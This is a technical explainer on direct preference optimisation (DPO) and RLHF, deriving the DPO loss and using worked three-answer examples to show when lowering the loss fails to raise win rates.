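# Direct preference optimisation and when it fails to raise win rates

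## What are preference data, reward models and win rates?

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) fine-tunes a language model on pairs of answers in which a person, or another model, has marked one answer as better. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proposed it as a replacement for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), an older procedure that uses the same data less directly. DPO became popular because it needs no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning, only a single loss that ordinary training code can minimise on a fixed set of pairs. However, a lower loss does not reliably bring a higher win rate. Win rate is the share of comparisons that the trained model's answers win against an opponent's, and it is the usual test of whether the training worked.

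### Language models as distributions over answers

A language model assigns probabilities to text. It works in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and for any run of tokens it gives every possible next token a probability. To produce an answer, software draws one token from those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again, until an end marker comes up. The probability of a whole answer y to a prompt x is therefore a product over its tokens t₁ to tₙ:

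π(y | x) = π(t₁ | x) × π(t₂ | x, t₁) × … × π(tₙ | x, t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

An answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so a three-token answer with token probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9 has probability 0.18. For an answer of several hundred tokens the product is tiny, so practitioners work with its logarithm, which is a sum, and mostly care about ratios, meaning how many times more likely an answer is under one model than under another. The literature calls a language model a policy, written π, when treating it as a probability distribution over answers to a prompt.

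A pretrained model continues text in the style of the web pages it was trained on, which is different from answering a question. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) narrows the gap by imitation. People write good answers to a set of prompts, and training raises the probability of each token in those answers given the tokens before it. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3 this way on about 13,000 prompts, as the first step towards InstructGPT. Even at this stage, before any preference training, the loss on held-out demonstrations began to worsen after one pass through the data, but further passes kept improving people's ratings of the answers, so they trained for 16 passes.

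### Preference pairs

Writing demonstrations is slow, and it is far easier for both people and models to tell a good answer from a bad one than to produce a good one. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert gives this difference as a core intuition for why comparison data works so well. The basic unit of this data is the preference pair, which consists of a prompt, two answers to it, and a label recording which answer the labeller preferred. The preferred answer is called "chosen" and the other "rejected".

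Ouyang and colleagues used a screening test to select about 40 contractors, then asked them to rank four to nine answers at a time from best to worst. A ranking of K answers contains K(K−1)/2 pairs, so nine answers yield 36. The rankings covered about 33,000 prompts, and most of the answers came from the supervised models. Labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, which is respectable for a subjective task, but a second labeller would still have disagreed with more than a quarter of the labels.

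Projects build preference pairs in different ways. Some ask labellers to grade the comparison on a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", then keep only which answer was preferred. Others score answers one at a time and pair the top-scoring answer with a random lower-scoring one. In mathematics, a script can build pairs without a labeller by pairing a correct solution with an incorrect one. Human labels are expensive (Lambert puts a smaller contract with a data vendor at around $500,000), so many teams use a language model instead. The proportions of human-labelled and model-labelled preference data behind the newest models are not public.

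"Chosen" means only that an answer was preferred to the other one in its pair, so both may be wrong or both excellent. The source of the answers also matters. Pairs can be offline, meaning fixed before training starts, or online, meaning sampled from the policy as it trains. Lambert reports a widespread working assumption that the best pairs come from the model being trained or a closely related one. Public datasets often don't meet this standard. For example, one of the datasets Rafailov and colleagues used, Anthropic's collection of 170,000 helpfulness and harmlessness dialogues, contains answers from a large model whose identity they did not know.

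### The two stages of RLHF

RLHF starts from the SFT model and a stock of preference pairs. Its first stage fits a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number, the reward r(x, y). Usually the network is a copy of the SFT model with a new final layer. Labels record only which answer won, so something has to connect them to rewards, and the customary link is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 for paired comparisons of any kind:

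P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The probability that a labeller prefers one answer to another is the logistic function σ of the difference between their rewards. Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5, and a gap of 2.2 gives 0.9. Training minimises the average of −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)), which makes the recorded labels as probable as possible. Because the formula uses only differences, adding the same constant to every reward leaves these probabilities unchanged. Ouyang and colleagues therefore shifted the rewards so that their human demonstrations had an average reward of zero.

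Bradley-Terry makes strong assumptions about preferences. It rules out cycles, in which a labeller prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and it assumes that the probabilities of A beating B and B beating C determine the probability of A beating C. In an example from Zhang and Ranganath's *Preference learning made easy* (2025), A beats B with probability 0.6 and B beats C with probability 0.7, so A has to beat C with probability 0.778, because the odds multiply (1.5 × 2.33 = 3.5, and 3.5/4.5 = 0.778). Real labellers may not follow this rule, but the model can still fit their choices well enough to be useful. In a test by Ouyang and colleagues, reward models predicted the choices of labellers whose data had gone into training 72% of the time and those of other labellers 70% of the time, which is close to the rate at which the labellers agreed among themselves.

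The second stage is the reinforcement learning. The policy generates answers to fresh prompts that carry no human labels, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm, typically proximal policy optimisation (PPO), shifts probability towards answers with high scores. Without a brake this tends to go wrong, because the reward model has learned from a limited range of answers and its scores mean little outside that range. The brake is a penalty on distance from the reference model, a frozen copy of the starting model, and the measure of distance is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

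KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y | x) × log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)], summed over all answers y

It is the average, over answers drawn from the policy, of the log of how many times likelier the policy makes each answer than the reference model does. It equals zero when the two distributions coincide and is positive otherwise. The second stage as a whole therefore maximises

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

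In the KL-regularised reward objective, the number β sets the strength of the penalty for moving the policy away from its starting point. The smaller β is, the further the policy can move to increase reward. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy within the range where the reward model is accurate, and it preserves variety by stopping the policy from collapsing onto a single high-reward answer.

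PPO-based RLHF has to run the policy, the reference model and the reward model together, usually with another network that helps PPO estimate how good an answer ought to be, and the policy has to generate new text throughout training. DPO keeps the preference pairs, the Bradley-Terry model, the reference model and β, but it doesn't need a separate reward model or generate text during training. When DPO appeared in May 2023, many groups were struggling to reproduce RLHF in the open, as Lambert recalls in *Lecture 6* of a course that accompanies his book. Most openly available "aligned" models had gone through only SFT. People found data and settings that made DPO work by about the autumn, and open models such as Zephyr-Beta and Tülu 2 then brought it into wide use.

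### Win rate

The win rate of a policy π against an opponent π₀ is the probability that a judge prefers the policy's answer to the opponent's, averaged three times over:

win rate = average over prompts x, over answers y from π, and over answers y₀ from π₀, of P(y preferred to y₀ | x)

An evaluator estimates the win rate by sampling an answer from the policy and one from its opponent for each test prompt, then counting how often the judge prefers the policy's answer. The win rate is an average over the policy's own answers, so each answer counts in proportion to how often the policy produces it. A superb answer that appears once in a thousand attempts therefore has almost no effect on the win rate, while a flaw in half of all answers lowers it a great deal.

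A win rate can be interpreted only if the opponent is named. Ouyang and colleagues used their largest SFT model, with 175 billion parameters, as the opponent because it performed near the middle of the models they compared. InstructGPT won about 73% of comparisons against it, while the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT won 85% against plain GPT-3. The opponent can also be a set of fixed texts. Rafailov and colleagues used human-written reference summaries for one task and the chosen answers in the test data for another.

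Ouyang and colleagues paid people to act as judges. Rafailov and colleagues used GPT-4 instead and checked it against human volunteers on summaries by a DPO model and a PPO model. With the prompt used for the main results, GPT-4 agreed with the volunteers on 67% of these comparisons, and the volunteers agreed with each other on 65%. Model judges are cheap enough to have become routine, but they have biases, such as a tendency to favour longer answers.

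Zhang and Ranganath argue that win rate is the only kind of evaluation that preference data support. They set two conditions for a score. When there is only one prompt and one answer on each side, the score must rise with the probability that the judge prefers the policy's answer. When prompts or answers come in a mixture, the score must be the correspondingly weighted average. They prove that only a win rate meets both conditions, though one may apply any increasing function to each preference probability before averaging. The proof depends mostly on the second condition, which comes close to assuming the conclusion. Someone who cares about the worst answers more than the average one would reject that condition. For anyone content with averages, the argument shows that other scores need some assumption from outside the data.

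### An example with three answers

Zhang and Ranganath also give a toy example with one prompt and three possible answers, a, b and c. The starting model, which is both the reference model and the opponent, assigns them probabilities 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4. The judge prefers a to b with probability 0.9 and b to c with probability 0.6. Under Bradley-Terry the odds multiply, so the odds that the judge prefers a to c are 9 × 1.5 = 13.5, which is a probability of 13.5/14.5, or about 0.93. The starting model therefore ranks b and c correctly but gives the best answer, a, only 10% of the time.

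Suppose a policy answers a. The opponent also answers a with probability 0.1, in which case each side wins with probability 0.5. The opponent answers b with probability 0.5, and a beats b with probability 0.9. It answers c with probability 0.4, and a beats c with probability 0.93. The average chance that a wins is therefore 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.93 ≈ 0.87. The same calculation gives 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.50 for b and 0.1 × 0.07 + 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.5 ≈ 0.41 for c. Setting the reward of c to zero, which Bradley-Terry permits, gives the rewards in the third column.

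| Answer | Probability under the starting model | Reward | Average chance of beating the starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.1 | 2.60 | 0.87 |
| b | 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| c | 0.4 | 0 | 0.41 |

Weighting the last column by the starting model's own probabilities gives its win rate against itself, which is 0.1 × 0.872 + 0.5 × 0.500 + 0.4 × 0.407 = 0.5. A policy's win rate against itself is always 0.5, because every win for one copy is a loss for the other.

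For any other policy, the win rate is 0.87 times its probability of a, plus 0.50 times its probability of b, plus 0.41 times its probability of c. The highest possible win rate is 0.87, which a policy gets by always answering a. Moving 0.1 of probability from b to a adds about 0.037 to the win rate, while moving the same amount from c to b adds only 0.009.

The KL penalty can favour a policy with a lower win rate. A policy that always answers a has the highest possible win rate, an average reward of 2.60 and a KL divergence of log(1/0.1) = 2.30 from the starting model. With β = 0.1 it scores 2.37 on the KL-regularised objective, while the starting model scores 0.46. With β = 1 it scores 0.30, which is lower than the starting model's score of still 0.46.

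## How is DPO derived, and what does the derivation assume?

The derivation starts from the KL-regularised reward objective that the second stage of RLHF maximises. This objective has an exact solution, but it contains a sum over every possible answer, which no one can compute for a language model. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the solution to express the reward in terms of the policy. They then substituted this expression into the Bradley-Terry model, which cancels the sum and gives the DPO loss.

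### Solving the KL-regularised reward objective

For a single prompt x, the objective is

J(π) = average over answers y from π of r(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The KL divergence is also an average over the policy's answers, so both terms fit into one average:

J(π) = average over y from π of [r(x, y) − β log (π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))]

Each answer contributes its reward minus a charge, and the charge grows as the policy makes the answer more likely than the reference model does. Because r is the same as β log exp(r/β), the reward can go inside the logarithm:

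J(π) = −β × average over y from π of log [π(y | x) / (π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β))]

This is almost a KL divergence between the policy and the expression in the denominator, which is the reference model with each answer's probability multiplied by exp(r/β). The only obstacle is that these products don't add up to 1. Dividing them by their sum Z(x) turns them into a proper distribution:

Z(x) = Σ π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β), summed over all answers y

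π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

With π* in place, the objective simplifies to

J(π) = β log Z(x) − β × KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term does not depend on the policy. A KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions are identical (Gibbs' inequality), so the best policy is π* itself, with a score of β log Z(x).

In the three-answer example with β = 1, the multipliers exp(r/β) for a, b and c are 13.5, 1.5 and 1.

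| Answer | Starting probability × multiplier | Divided by Z = 2.50 |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0.1 × 13.5 = 1.35 | 0.54 |
| b | 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75 | 0.30 |
| c | 0.4 × 1 = 0.40 | 0.16 |

The optimal policy gives a, b and c probabilities of 0.54, 0.30 and 0.16. It scores log 2.50 = 0.92 on the objective, compared with 0.46 for the starting model and 0.30 for a policy that always answers a. Answer b's probability falls from 0.5 to 0.3, even though the judge prefers it to c, because an answer gains probability only if its reward exceeds β log Z(x). Here that threshold is 0.92, and b's reward is 0.41.

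Rafailov and colleagues credit this solution to earlier work. It had been of little direct use for language models because Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ answers of 100 tokens. PPO avoids computing the sum by using sampled answers to move towards the solution in small steps.

### Expressing the reward through the policy

Taking logarithms of the formula for π* and rearranging gives the reward:

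r(x, y) = β log (π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

The first term on the right is the implicit reward. One can calculate it for any policy, including those trained without rewards. It is positive for answers that the policy makes more likely than the reference model does, and negative for answers it makes less likely. In the example with β = 1, the implicit rewards of a, b and c are log(0.54/0.1) = 1.69, log(0.30/0.5) = −0.51 and log(0.16/0.4) = −0.92. Each is 0.92 below the true reward, so the differences between answers are correct.

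Bradley-Terry uses only differences in reward, and β log Z(x) is the same for both answers in a pair because they share a prompt. It therefore drops out:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(β log (π*(y₁ | x) / π_ref(y₁ | x)) − β log (π*(y₂ | x) / π_ref(y₂ | x)))

For a against b, the implicit rewards differ by 1.69 + 0.51 = 2.20, and σ(2.20) is 0.9, as it should be. Z(x) cancels because the two answers being compared share a prompt. A score for a single answer, such as a thumbs-up, would leave Z(x) in the formula. Z(x) also cancels for full rankings under the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry by having the labeller pick the best answer, then the best of the rest, and so on.

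Rafailov and colleagues prove that writing rewards as log ratios of probabilities doesn't restrict which rewards the method can learn, provided β is positive and the reference model gives every answer some probability. They group together all reward functions that differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt. Reward functions in the same group imply the same preferences and the same optimal policy, so it doesn't matter which of them the method learns. Each group contains exactly one reward function of the form β log(π/π_ref), where π is a valid probability distribution.

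The term β log Z(x) also has a role in PPO, where Rafailov and colleagues interpret it as a baseline, the level against which to judge an answer to a given prompt. Omitting it doesn't change PPO's optimum, but it can make the gradient estimates so noisy that training becomes unstable. Implementers have therefore estimated it with an extra network or with the reward of a human-written answer, whereas DPO needs no estimate.

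### The DPO loss and its gradient

The formula above gives the preference probabilities implied by the optimal policy. To train, one substitutes the policy π being trained for π* and adjusts it until the recorded labels are as probable as possible. This is how RLHF fits a reward model, with the implicit reward standing in for the reward network. The resulting loss is

L_DPO = − average over pairs of log σ(β log (π(chosen | x) / π_ref(chosen | x)) − β log (π(rejected | x) / π_ref(rejected | x)))

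DPO computes the loss on each preference pair from four log-probabilities, those of the chosen and rejected answers under the policy and under the reference model. Suppose the reference model gives log-probabilities of −40 to the chosen answer and −38 to the rejected one, and after some training the policy gives −39 and −41. The log ratios are +1 and −3, a difference of 4. With β = 0.1, the implicit rewards differ by 0.4, the model's probability for the recorded label is σ(0.4) = 0.60, and the loss on this pair is 0.51. At the start of training, when the policy and the reference model are identical, the loss is log 2 = 0.69 on every pair, regardless of how the reference model ranks the two answers.

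Training follows the gradient of the loss, which is the direction in which changes to the model's parameters raise the loss fastest:

∇L_DPO = −β × average over pairs of w × [∇ log π(chosen | x) − ∇ log π(rejected | x)]

where w = σ(implicit reward of rejected − implicit reward of chosen)

The bracket, with the minus sign in front, means that a training step tends to raise the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. The weight w, which starts at 0.5 for every pair, is the probability that the current implicit rewards assign to the wrong label. If the implicit rewards favour the chosen answer by 2.2, the weight is 0.1, and if they favour the rejected answer by 2.2, it is 0.9, so training concentrates on pairs that the implicit rewards get wrong. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler version without this weight could cause the model to degenerate.

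The weight depends on how far the policy has moved from the reference model, not on whether the policy now ranks the pair correctly. In the numerical example above, the reference model gave the rejected answer about seven times the probability of the chosen one. If training had raised the chosen answer's log-probability by only 1 and left the rejected answer's unchanged, the weight would have dropped below 0.5 even though the rejected answer was still likelier under the policy.

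Noisy labels give the loss a stopping point. Take two answers y₁ and y₂ that appear together many times in the data, with labellers preferring y₁ in a share p of cases. Pairs labelled in favour of y₁ push its relative probability up and pairs labelled the other way push it down. Adding the two pushes gives a net force proportional to

p − σ(implicit reward of y₁ − implicit reward of y₂)

The force falls to zero when the implicit preference probability equals the labellers' actual rate. For b against c, where the judge prefers b 60% of the time, this happens at an implicit reward gap of 0.41. The loss on such pairs can fall no lower than 0.67, barely below its starting value of 0.69, because nobody can predict labels this noisy much better than a coin toss. The minimum loss depends heavily on how often labellers agree, and for a against b it is 0.33.

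### How β changes the win rate

In the DPO loss, which contains no KL term, β sets how far the policy must move from the reference model to fit a given preference. If labellers prefer a to b with probability 0.9, their odds are 9 to 1, and the loss is lowest when the policy's odds of a against b are 9^(1/β) times the reference model's. This factor is 1.25 with β = 10, 9 with β = 1, and about 3.5 billion with β = 0.1.

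The table gives the optimal policy for the three-answer example of Zhang and Ranganath at these values, with the starting model as the opponent.

| β | Probability of a | Probability of b | Probability of c | KL from starting model | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.003 | 51% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.61 | 69% |
| 0.1 | almost 1 | almost 0 | almost 0 | 2.30 | 87% |

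For β = 1, the win rate is the average of each answer's chance of beating the starting model, weighted by the new probabilities: 0.54 × 0.872 + 0.30 × 0.500 + 0.16 × 0.407 = 0.686. At β = 10, the policy is exactly optimal for its objective but beats the starting model only 51% of the time. It still makes b four times as likely as a, because the starting model made b five times as likely and optimising the objective reduces that ratio only by a factor of 1.25. At β = 0.1, the win rate is, to within rounding, the highest any policy can reach against the starting model.

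A smaller β always looks better here because the example uses the true rewards. In practice, the rewards come from a finite set of labels, and a policy that can move far may exploit their errors. Lambert describes a trade-off between a policy that barely moves and one that over-optimises. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) criticises DPO more strongly, arguing that it needs a large β to avoid overfitting to the reward function, and that this causes high bias, meaning the solution is held well away from the best policy.

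Rafailov and colleagues used β = 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarising Reddit posts. These values don't carry over directly to other datasets, because the optimal policy depends on r/β. When labellers are nearly indifferent, the rewards are close together, so a given β moves the policy less far from the reference policy than when their preferences are strong.

Lambert also notes that the final KL divergence in DPO is static, because the dataset and β together determine the solution that training approaches. In online reinforcement learning, the penalty applies to each newly sampled answer, and some implementations adjust β during training to keep the divergence near a target. If a DPO policy moves too far from the reference model, the user usually has to stop training earlier or retrain with a different β.

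### The conditions behind the result

The claim that DPO finds the policy RLHF is looking for, and that this policy is the one we want, rests on five conditions.

1. Preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model. Without this, there may be no reward function whose differences reproduce the labellers' choices, and the formula that links the policy to their preferences no longer holds.
2. The pairs cover the answers that the policy may come to give. Without this, very different policies can share the lowest loss; if every pair compared b with c, for instance, the labels would leave the probability of a undetermined.
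3. The model can represent the required policy. Without this, π* is out of reach, and DPO and RLHF may settle on different substitutes for it.
4. Training fully minimises the loss. Without this, the proof gives no guarantee about the policy that training actually produces.
5. Success means reward under the same preferences, traded against KL divergence. Without this, DPO can find the optimal policy for its objective and still do poorly on the evaluation.

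The first condition fails when preferences are deterministic, meaning that labellers always choose the same answer. A preference probability of 1 corresponds to an infinite reward gap. The net force in the previous part is then 1 − σ(gap), which is positive for any finite gap, so the loss keeps falling as the policy drives the rejected answer's relative probability towards zero. This happens at every value of β, so the KL penalty no longer restrains the policy. Azar and colleagues raised this problem, and *Improving Attributed Text Generation of Large Language Models via Preference Learning* (2024) restates it, adding that preferences are deterministic in most cases. Real labellers often disagree, but most datasets contain each pair only once, so the recorded preference for that pair is always 100%. A network that fits thousands of similar pairs with the same parameters may still average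 out their disagreements, and stopping early limits the damage, but neither safeguard comes from the derivation.

Azar and colleagues also placed DPO within a wider family of objectives. According to *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), each objective in the family maximises the average of some non-decreasing function Ψ of the probability that the policy's answer wins, minus the usual KL penalty. Choosing Ψ(q) = log(q/(1 − q)), the log-odds, gives the same optimum as DPO, but only if Bradley-Terry holds, because the log-odds of winning then equal the difference in rewards. Choosing Ψ(q) = q gives the win rate, still with the KL penalty, and Azar and colleagues built identity preference optimisation (IPO) on that choice. IPO doesn't need the Bradley-Terry model, and its loss is a squared error with a finite target for the gap between the two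 log ratios, so even unanimous labels don't push the policy without limit.

Whoever collects the data partly controls the second condition. In the standard recipe from Rafailov and colleagues, the reference model generates both answers in every pair before labelling. When the model that generated a public dataset's answers is unavailable, they first fine-tune a model on the chosen answers and use it as the reference, which reduces the mismatch between the reference model and the data. Even the standard recipe covers only the kinds of answers the reference model tends to generate, and a policy trained with a small β may start to generate other kinds.

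Under the third condition, the derivation treats the policy as a table in which every answer to every prompt has its own freely adjustable probability. A neural network has far fewer parameters than such a table has entries, so changing one answer's probability changes others too. *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that, given unlimited Bradley-Terry labels, minimising the DPO loss selects the implicit reward, among those the network can express, whose preference probabilities are closest to the true ones. Distance is measured by the KL divergence for each pair, weighted by how often the pair appears in the data. If the network can express the true reward, the distance is zero and DPO finds the RLHF policy, whatever the pair frequencies. Otherwise, the result depends on those frequencies, and DPO is no longer equivalent to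 RLHF.

One experiment by Rafailov and colleagues came fairly close to this setting. They had GPT-2-large continue 25,000 opening fragments of film reviews, sampled four continuations of each, and used a sentiment classifier to label all six pairs per fragment. The classifier's score served as the true reward, so they could measure reward and KL divergence directly. Across 22 training runs with various methods and settings, DPO reached the highest reward at every level of KL divergence, beating even a version of PPO trained on the classifier's own scores. DPO and PPO are meant to share an optimum, so PPO probably failed to reach it. The result is good evidence that DPO optimises effectively in this small task. It is weaker evidence for the derivation, because the labels always favoured the more positive continuation, which makes the preferences deterministic.

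A recent paper disputes the equivalence on other grounds. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) claims that DPO and RLHF optimise equivalent objectives if and only if every pair satisfies

log (π_ref(chosen | x) / π_ref(rejected | x)) > −(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) / β

The inequality fails when the reference model ranks a pair so badly that even the optimal RLHF policy still makes the rejected answer more likely. In the three-answer example with β = 10, the left side for a against b is log(0.1/0.5) = −1.61 and the right side is −0.22, so the inequality fails. But RLHF and DPO still have the same optimum. RLHF's solution raises the log ratio of a to b by 0.22, and with labellers preferring a 90% of the time, the DPO loss is lowest at the same point. The extra condition is therefore unnecessary, given Bradley-Terry labels and a fully minimised loss. The paper describes DPO as maximising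 the policy's relative advantage over the reference model, which fairly describes training on pairs whose labels all favour the same answer. In that case, DPO overshoots the RLHF solution whether or not the inequality holds.

A shared optimum is nevertheless a limited guarantee. When the conditions hold, the shortfall of a policy on each method's own measure is

for RLHF: β × KL(π ‖ π*)

for DPO: average over pairs of the KL divergence between the true preference probability and the one implied by π

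Both are zero at π*. Elsewhere they measure different things, because the first averages over the policy's answers and the second over pairs in the dataset. Zhang and Ranganath point out that the expression inside the DPO loss stands in for the labellers' preference probabilities but equals them only once the policy has reached the target. In the three-answer example with β = 1, a policy that always answers a has the highest possible win rate, but its RLHF score is 0.62 below the best possible. If the data include comparisons of a with b, its DPO loss is infinite, because labellers sometimes prefer b and this policy gives b zero probability.

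## Can the DPO loss improve while the win rate falls?

It can, as the three-answer example shows. In a 2025 ICML paper, Zhang and Ranganath trace the problem to two features of the loss. The loss averages over the pairs in the dataset, whereas the win rate averages over the answers the policy writes. The loss also relies on preference probabilities that the policy implies, and these are wrong until training reaches the optimum, even if every pair is fresh.

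### Correspondence and consistency

An objective has win-rate correspondence if any improvement in the objective also improves the win rate. It has win-rate consistency if its best solution also has the best attainable win rate. Correspondence matters during training because consistency describes only the best solution, and real training always stops before reaching it.

Most preference methods deliberately keep the policy close to a reference model, so they cannot have either property in its plain form. Zhang and Ranganath therefore define regularised versions of both properties that use a penalised win rate, which is the win rate minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model.

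The definition of "win rate" used here allows applying an increasing function to each preference probability before averaging. For DPO, that function is the log-odds. Under Bradley-Terry, the log-odds of winning equal the difference between two rewards, so a policy's average log-odds of beating an opponent equal its average reward minus the opponent's. Because the opponent's average reward is constant, the penalised win rate equals the KL-regularised reward objective up to that constant.

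| Training objective | Win-rate correspondence | Win-rate consistency | Regularised correspondence | Regularised consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Win rate minus β × KL | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| DPO loss | No | No | No | Yes |

DPO's one "yes" comes from its derivation. When the derivation's conditions hold, π* minimises the DPO loss and maximises the KL-regularised reward objective. DPO lacks plain consistency because π* stays close to the reference model. With β = 1, for example, π* wins 69% of comparisons against the starting model, while a policy that always gives answer *a* wins 87%.

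The choice of log-odds makes little difference in this example. If the score is the ordinary win rate minus a KL penalty, π* is not exactly optimal for any penalty strength. But no policy with the same KL divergence has an ordinary win rate as much as 0.001 higher than that of π*.

Supervised fine-tuning on the chosen answers alone does worse than DPO on these definitions. Zhang and Ranganath prove that it lacks these properties too, because its best solution copies the distribution of chosen answers. If the starting model generates both answers in every pair, that distribution is 0.17, 0.50 and 0.33 for a, b and c, which wins only 53% of comparisons. The mediocre answer b remains the most common because the starting model generates it so often.

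Regularised consistency also fails if preferences don't follow Bradley-Terry. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact test. Bradley-Terry holds if and only if, for any three answers, the log-odds of the first beating the second, the second beating the third and the third beating the first add up to zero. In the example the total is log 9 + log 1.5 − log 13.5 = 0. If the judge preferred a to c with probability 0.7 instead of 0.93, the total would be 1.76, even though the judge would still rank a above b and b above c. Wills and colleagues call the average squared total the triangle-curl. They show that, for preferences and scores within fixed limits, it sets a lower bound on the gap between DPO's loss and the best possible loss, however large the network is.

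A network that is too small causes a different failure. Gopalan and colleagues built a one-parameter policy for which DPO lowered the average reward even though the preferences followed the Bradley-Terry model.

### When the pairs leave out an answer

Suppose that every training pair compares a with b, that β = 1, and that training moves the policy's probabilities of a, b and c to 0.05, 0.05 and 0.90.

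| Answer | Before | After | Log ratio to the starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.10 | 0.05 | −0.69 |
| b | 0.50 | 0.05 | −2.30 |
| c | 0.40 | 0.90 | +0.81 |

Both a and b have become less likely, but b has lost far more. The gap between their implied rewards is −0.69 + 2.30 = 1.61, so the policy implies that a beats b with probability σ(1.61) = 0.83. The judge prefers a 90% of the time, which makes the average loss

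0.9 × (−log 0.83) + 0.1 × (−log 0.17) = 0.34

The loss began at 0.69 and its lowest possible value on these pairs is 0.33, so by this measure training is almost complete. But the policy now gives the worst answer nine times out of ten. Its win rate against the starting model is

0.05 × 0.87 + 0.05 × 0.50 + 0.90 × 0.41 = 0.43

which is down from 0.50. The KL divergence has risen from 0 to 0.58, so the policy is worse on both parts of the penalised win rate, and no choice of penalty could make the change an improvement. This one case rules out correspondence in both its plain and its regularised form.

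The loss depends only on the ratio of a's probability to b's, so it is unaffected by c, and it reaches its minimum whenever a is 1.8 times as likely as b. Policies that meet this condition have win rates anywhere from 0.41, if they almost always answer c, to 0.74, if they never do. The win rate drops below 0.50 once c has more than about 72% of the probability. In *Energy-Based Preference Model Offers Better Offline Alignment than the Bradley-Terry Preference Model*, Hong, Zhang and colleagues make the general point that the DPO loss may have several minimisers, only one of which has the required relationship to the true reward.

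The loss allows this outcome but doesn't force it. If the model stored a separate adjustable score for each answer and converted the scores to probabilities with a softmax, gradient descent on these pairs would raise the score of a, lower that of b and leave c's unchanged. The probabilities of a, b and c would end at about 0.35, 0.19 and 0.46, with a win rate of 0.59. A neural network shares its parameters among all answers, so how the probabilities change depends on the network and the data. The counterexample proves that lowering the loss doesn't guarantee a higher win rate, but it doesn't show how often training goes wrong in this way.

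Wider coverage restores consistency. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) proves that the DPO loss has exactly one best policy when the sampling of pairs gives every answer some probability. With Bradley-Terry labels, that policy is π*. But correspondence still fails. If a fifth of the pairs involve c, half of them against a and half against b, the policy at 0.05, 0.05 and 0.90 has a loss of 0.63. This is still lower than the starting model's 0.69, and the policy's win rate is still 0.43.

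### When every pair is fresh

The obvious remedy is to collect new pairs from the policy as it trains, so that the data always cover what it writes. Zhang and Ranganath argue that this isn't enough, and the gradient of the loss shows why. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) writes it in a form equivalent to

∇L_DPO = −β × average over pairs of [P(y₁ preferred to y₂) − σ(implicit reward of y₁ − implicit reward of y₂)] × [∇ log π(y₁ | x) − ∇ log π(y₂ | x)]

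The first bracket is the difference between the true preference probability and the one the policy implies. Before training, the implied probability is 0.5 for every pair. If the reference model also generated both answers in each pair, the average is then exactly twice the gradient of the win rate against the reference model. This is because an answer's true preference probability minus 0.5, averaged over the reference model's answers, is its chance of beating that model minus 0.5. The gradient of the loss is therefore −2β times the win-rate gradient.

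So the first small step of DPO on such data raises the win rate, even without assuming Bradley-Terry preferences. In the example with β = 1, moving 0.01 of probability from c to a raises the win rate by 0.0047 and lowers the loss by 0.0087, nearly twice as much.

The match ends after the first step, when the implied probabilities start to differ from pair to pair. They equal the true probabilities only at π*. In between, the loss depends partly on how well calibrated the policy's implied preferences are, which doesn't affect the win rate.

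Two policies in the same three-answer setting illustrate the problem. The second most likely answer is c under one policy and b under the other. Each training pair contains one answer from the policy and one from the starting model, and β is again 1.

| | c-leaning policy | b-leaning policy |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of a, b, c | 0.60, 0.07, 0.33 | 0.56, 0.43, 0.01 |
| DPO loss | 0.59 | 0.64 |
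| Win rate | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| KL from starting model | 0.87 | 0.86 |

The c-leaning policy has the lower DPO loss, so choosing by loss would select it over the other policy. But it has a lower win rate, a larger KL divergence and a worse score on the KL-regularised reward objective (0.72 against 0.77).

The preference probabilities that each policy implies explain the result.

| Pair | True probability that the first answer wins | Implied by the c-leaning policy (loss) | Implied by the b-leaning policy (loss) |
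|---|---|---|---|
| a against b | 0.90 | 0.98 (0.40) | 0.87 (0.33) |
| b against c | 0.60 | 0.15 (1.22) | 0.97 (1.44) |
| a against c | 0.93 | 0.88 (0.27) | 0.996 (0.38) |

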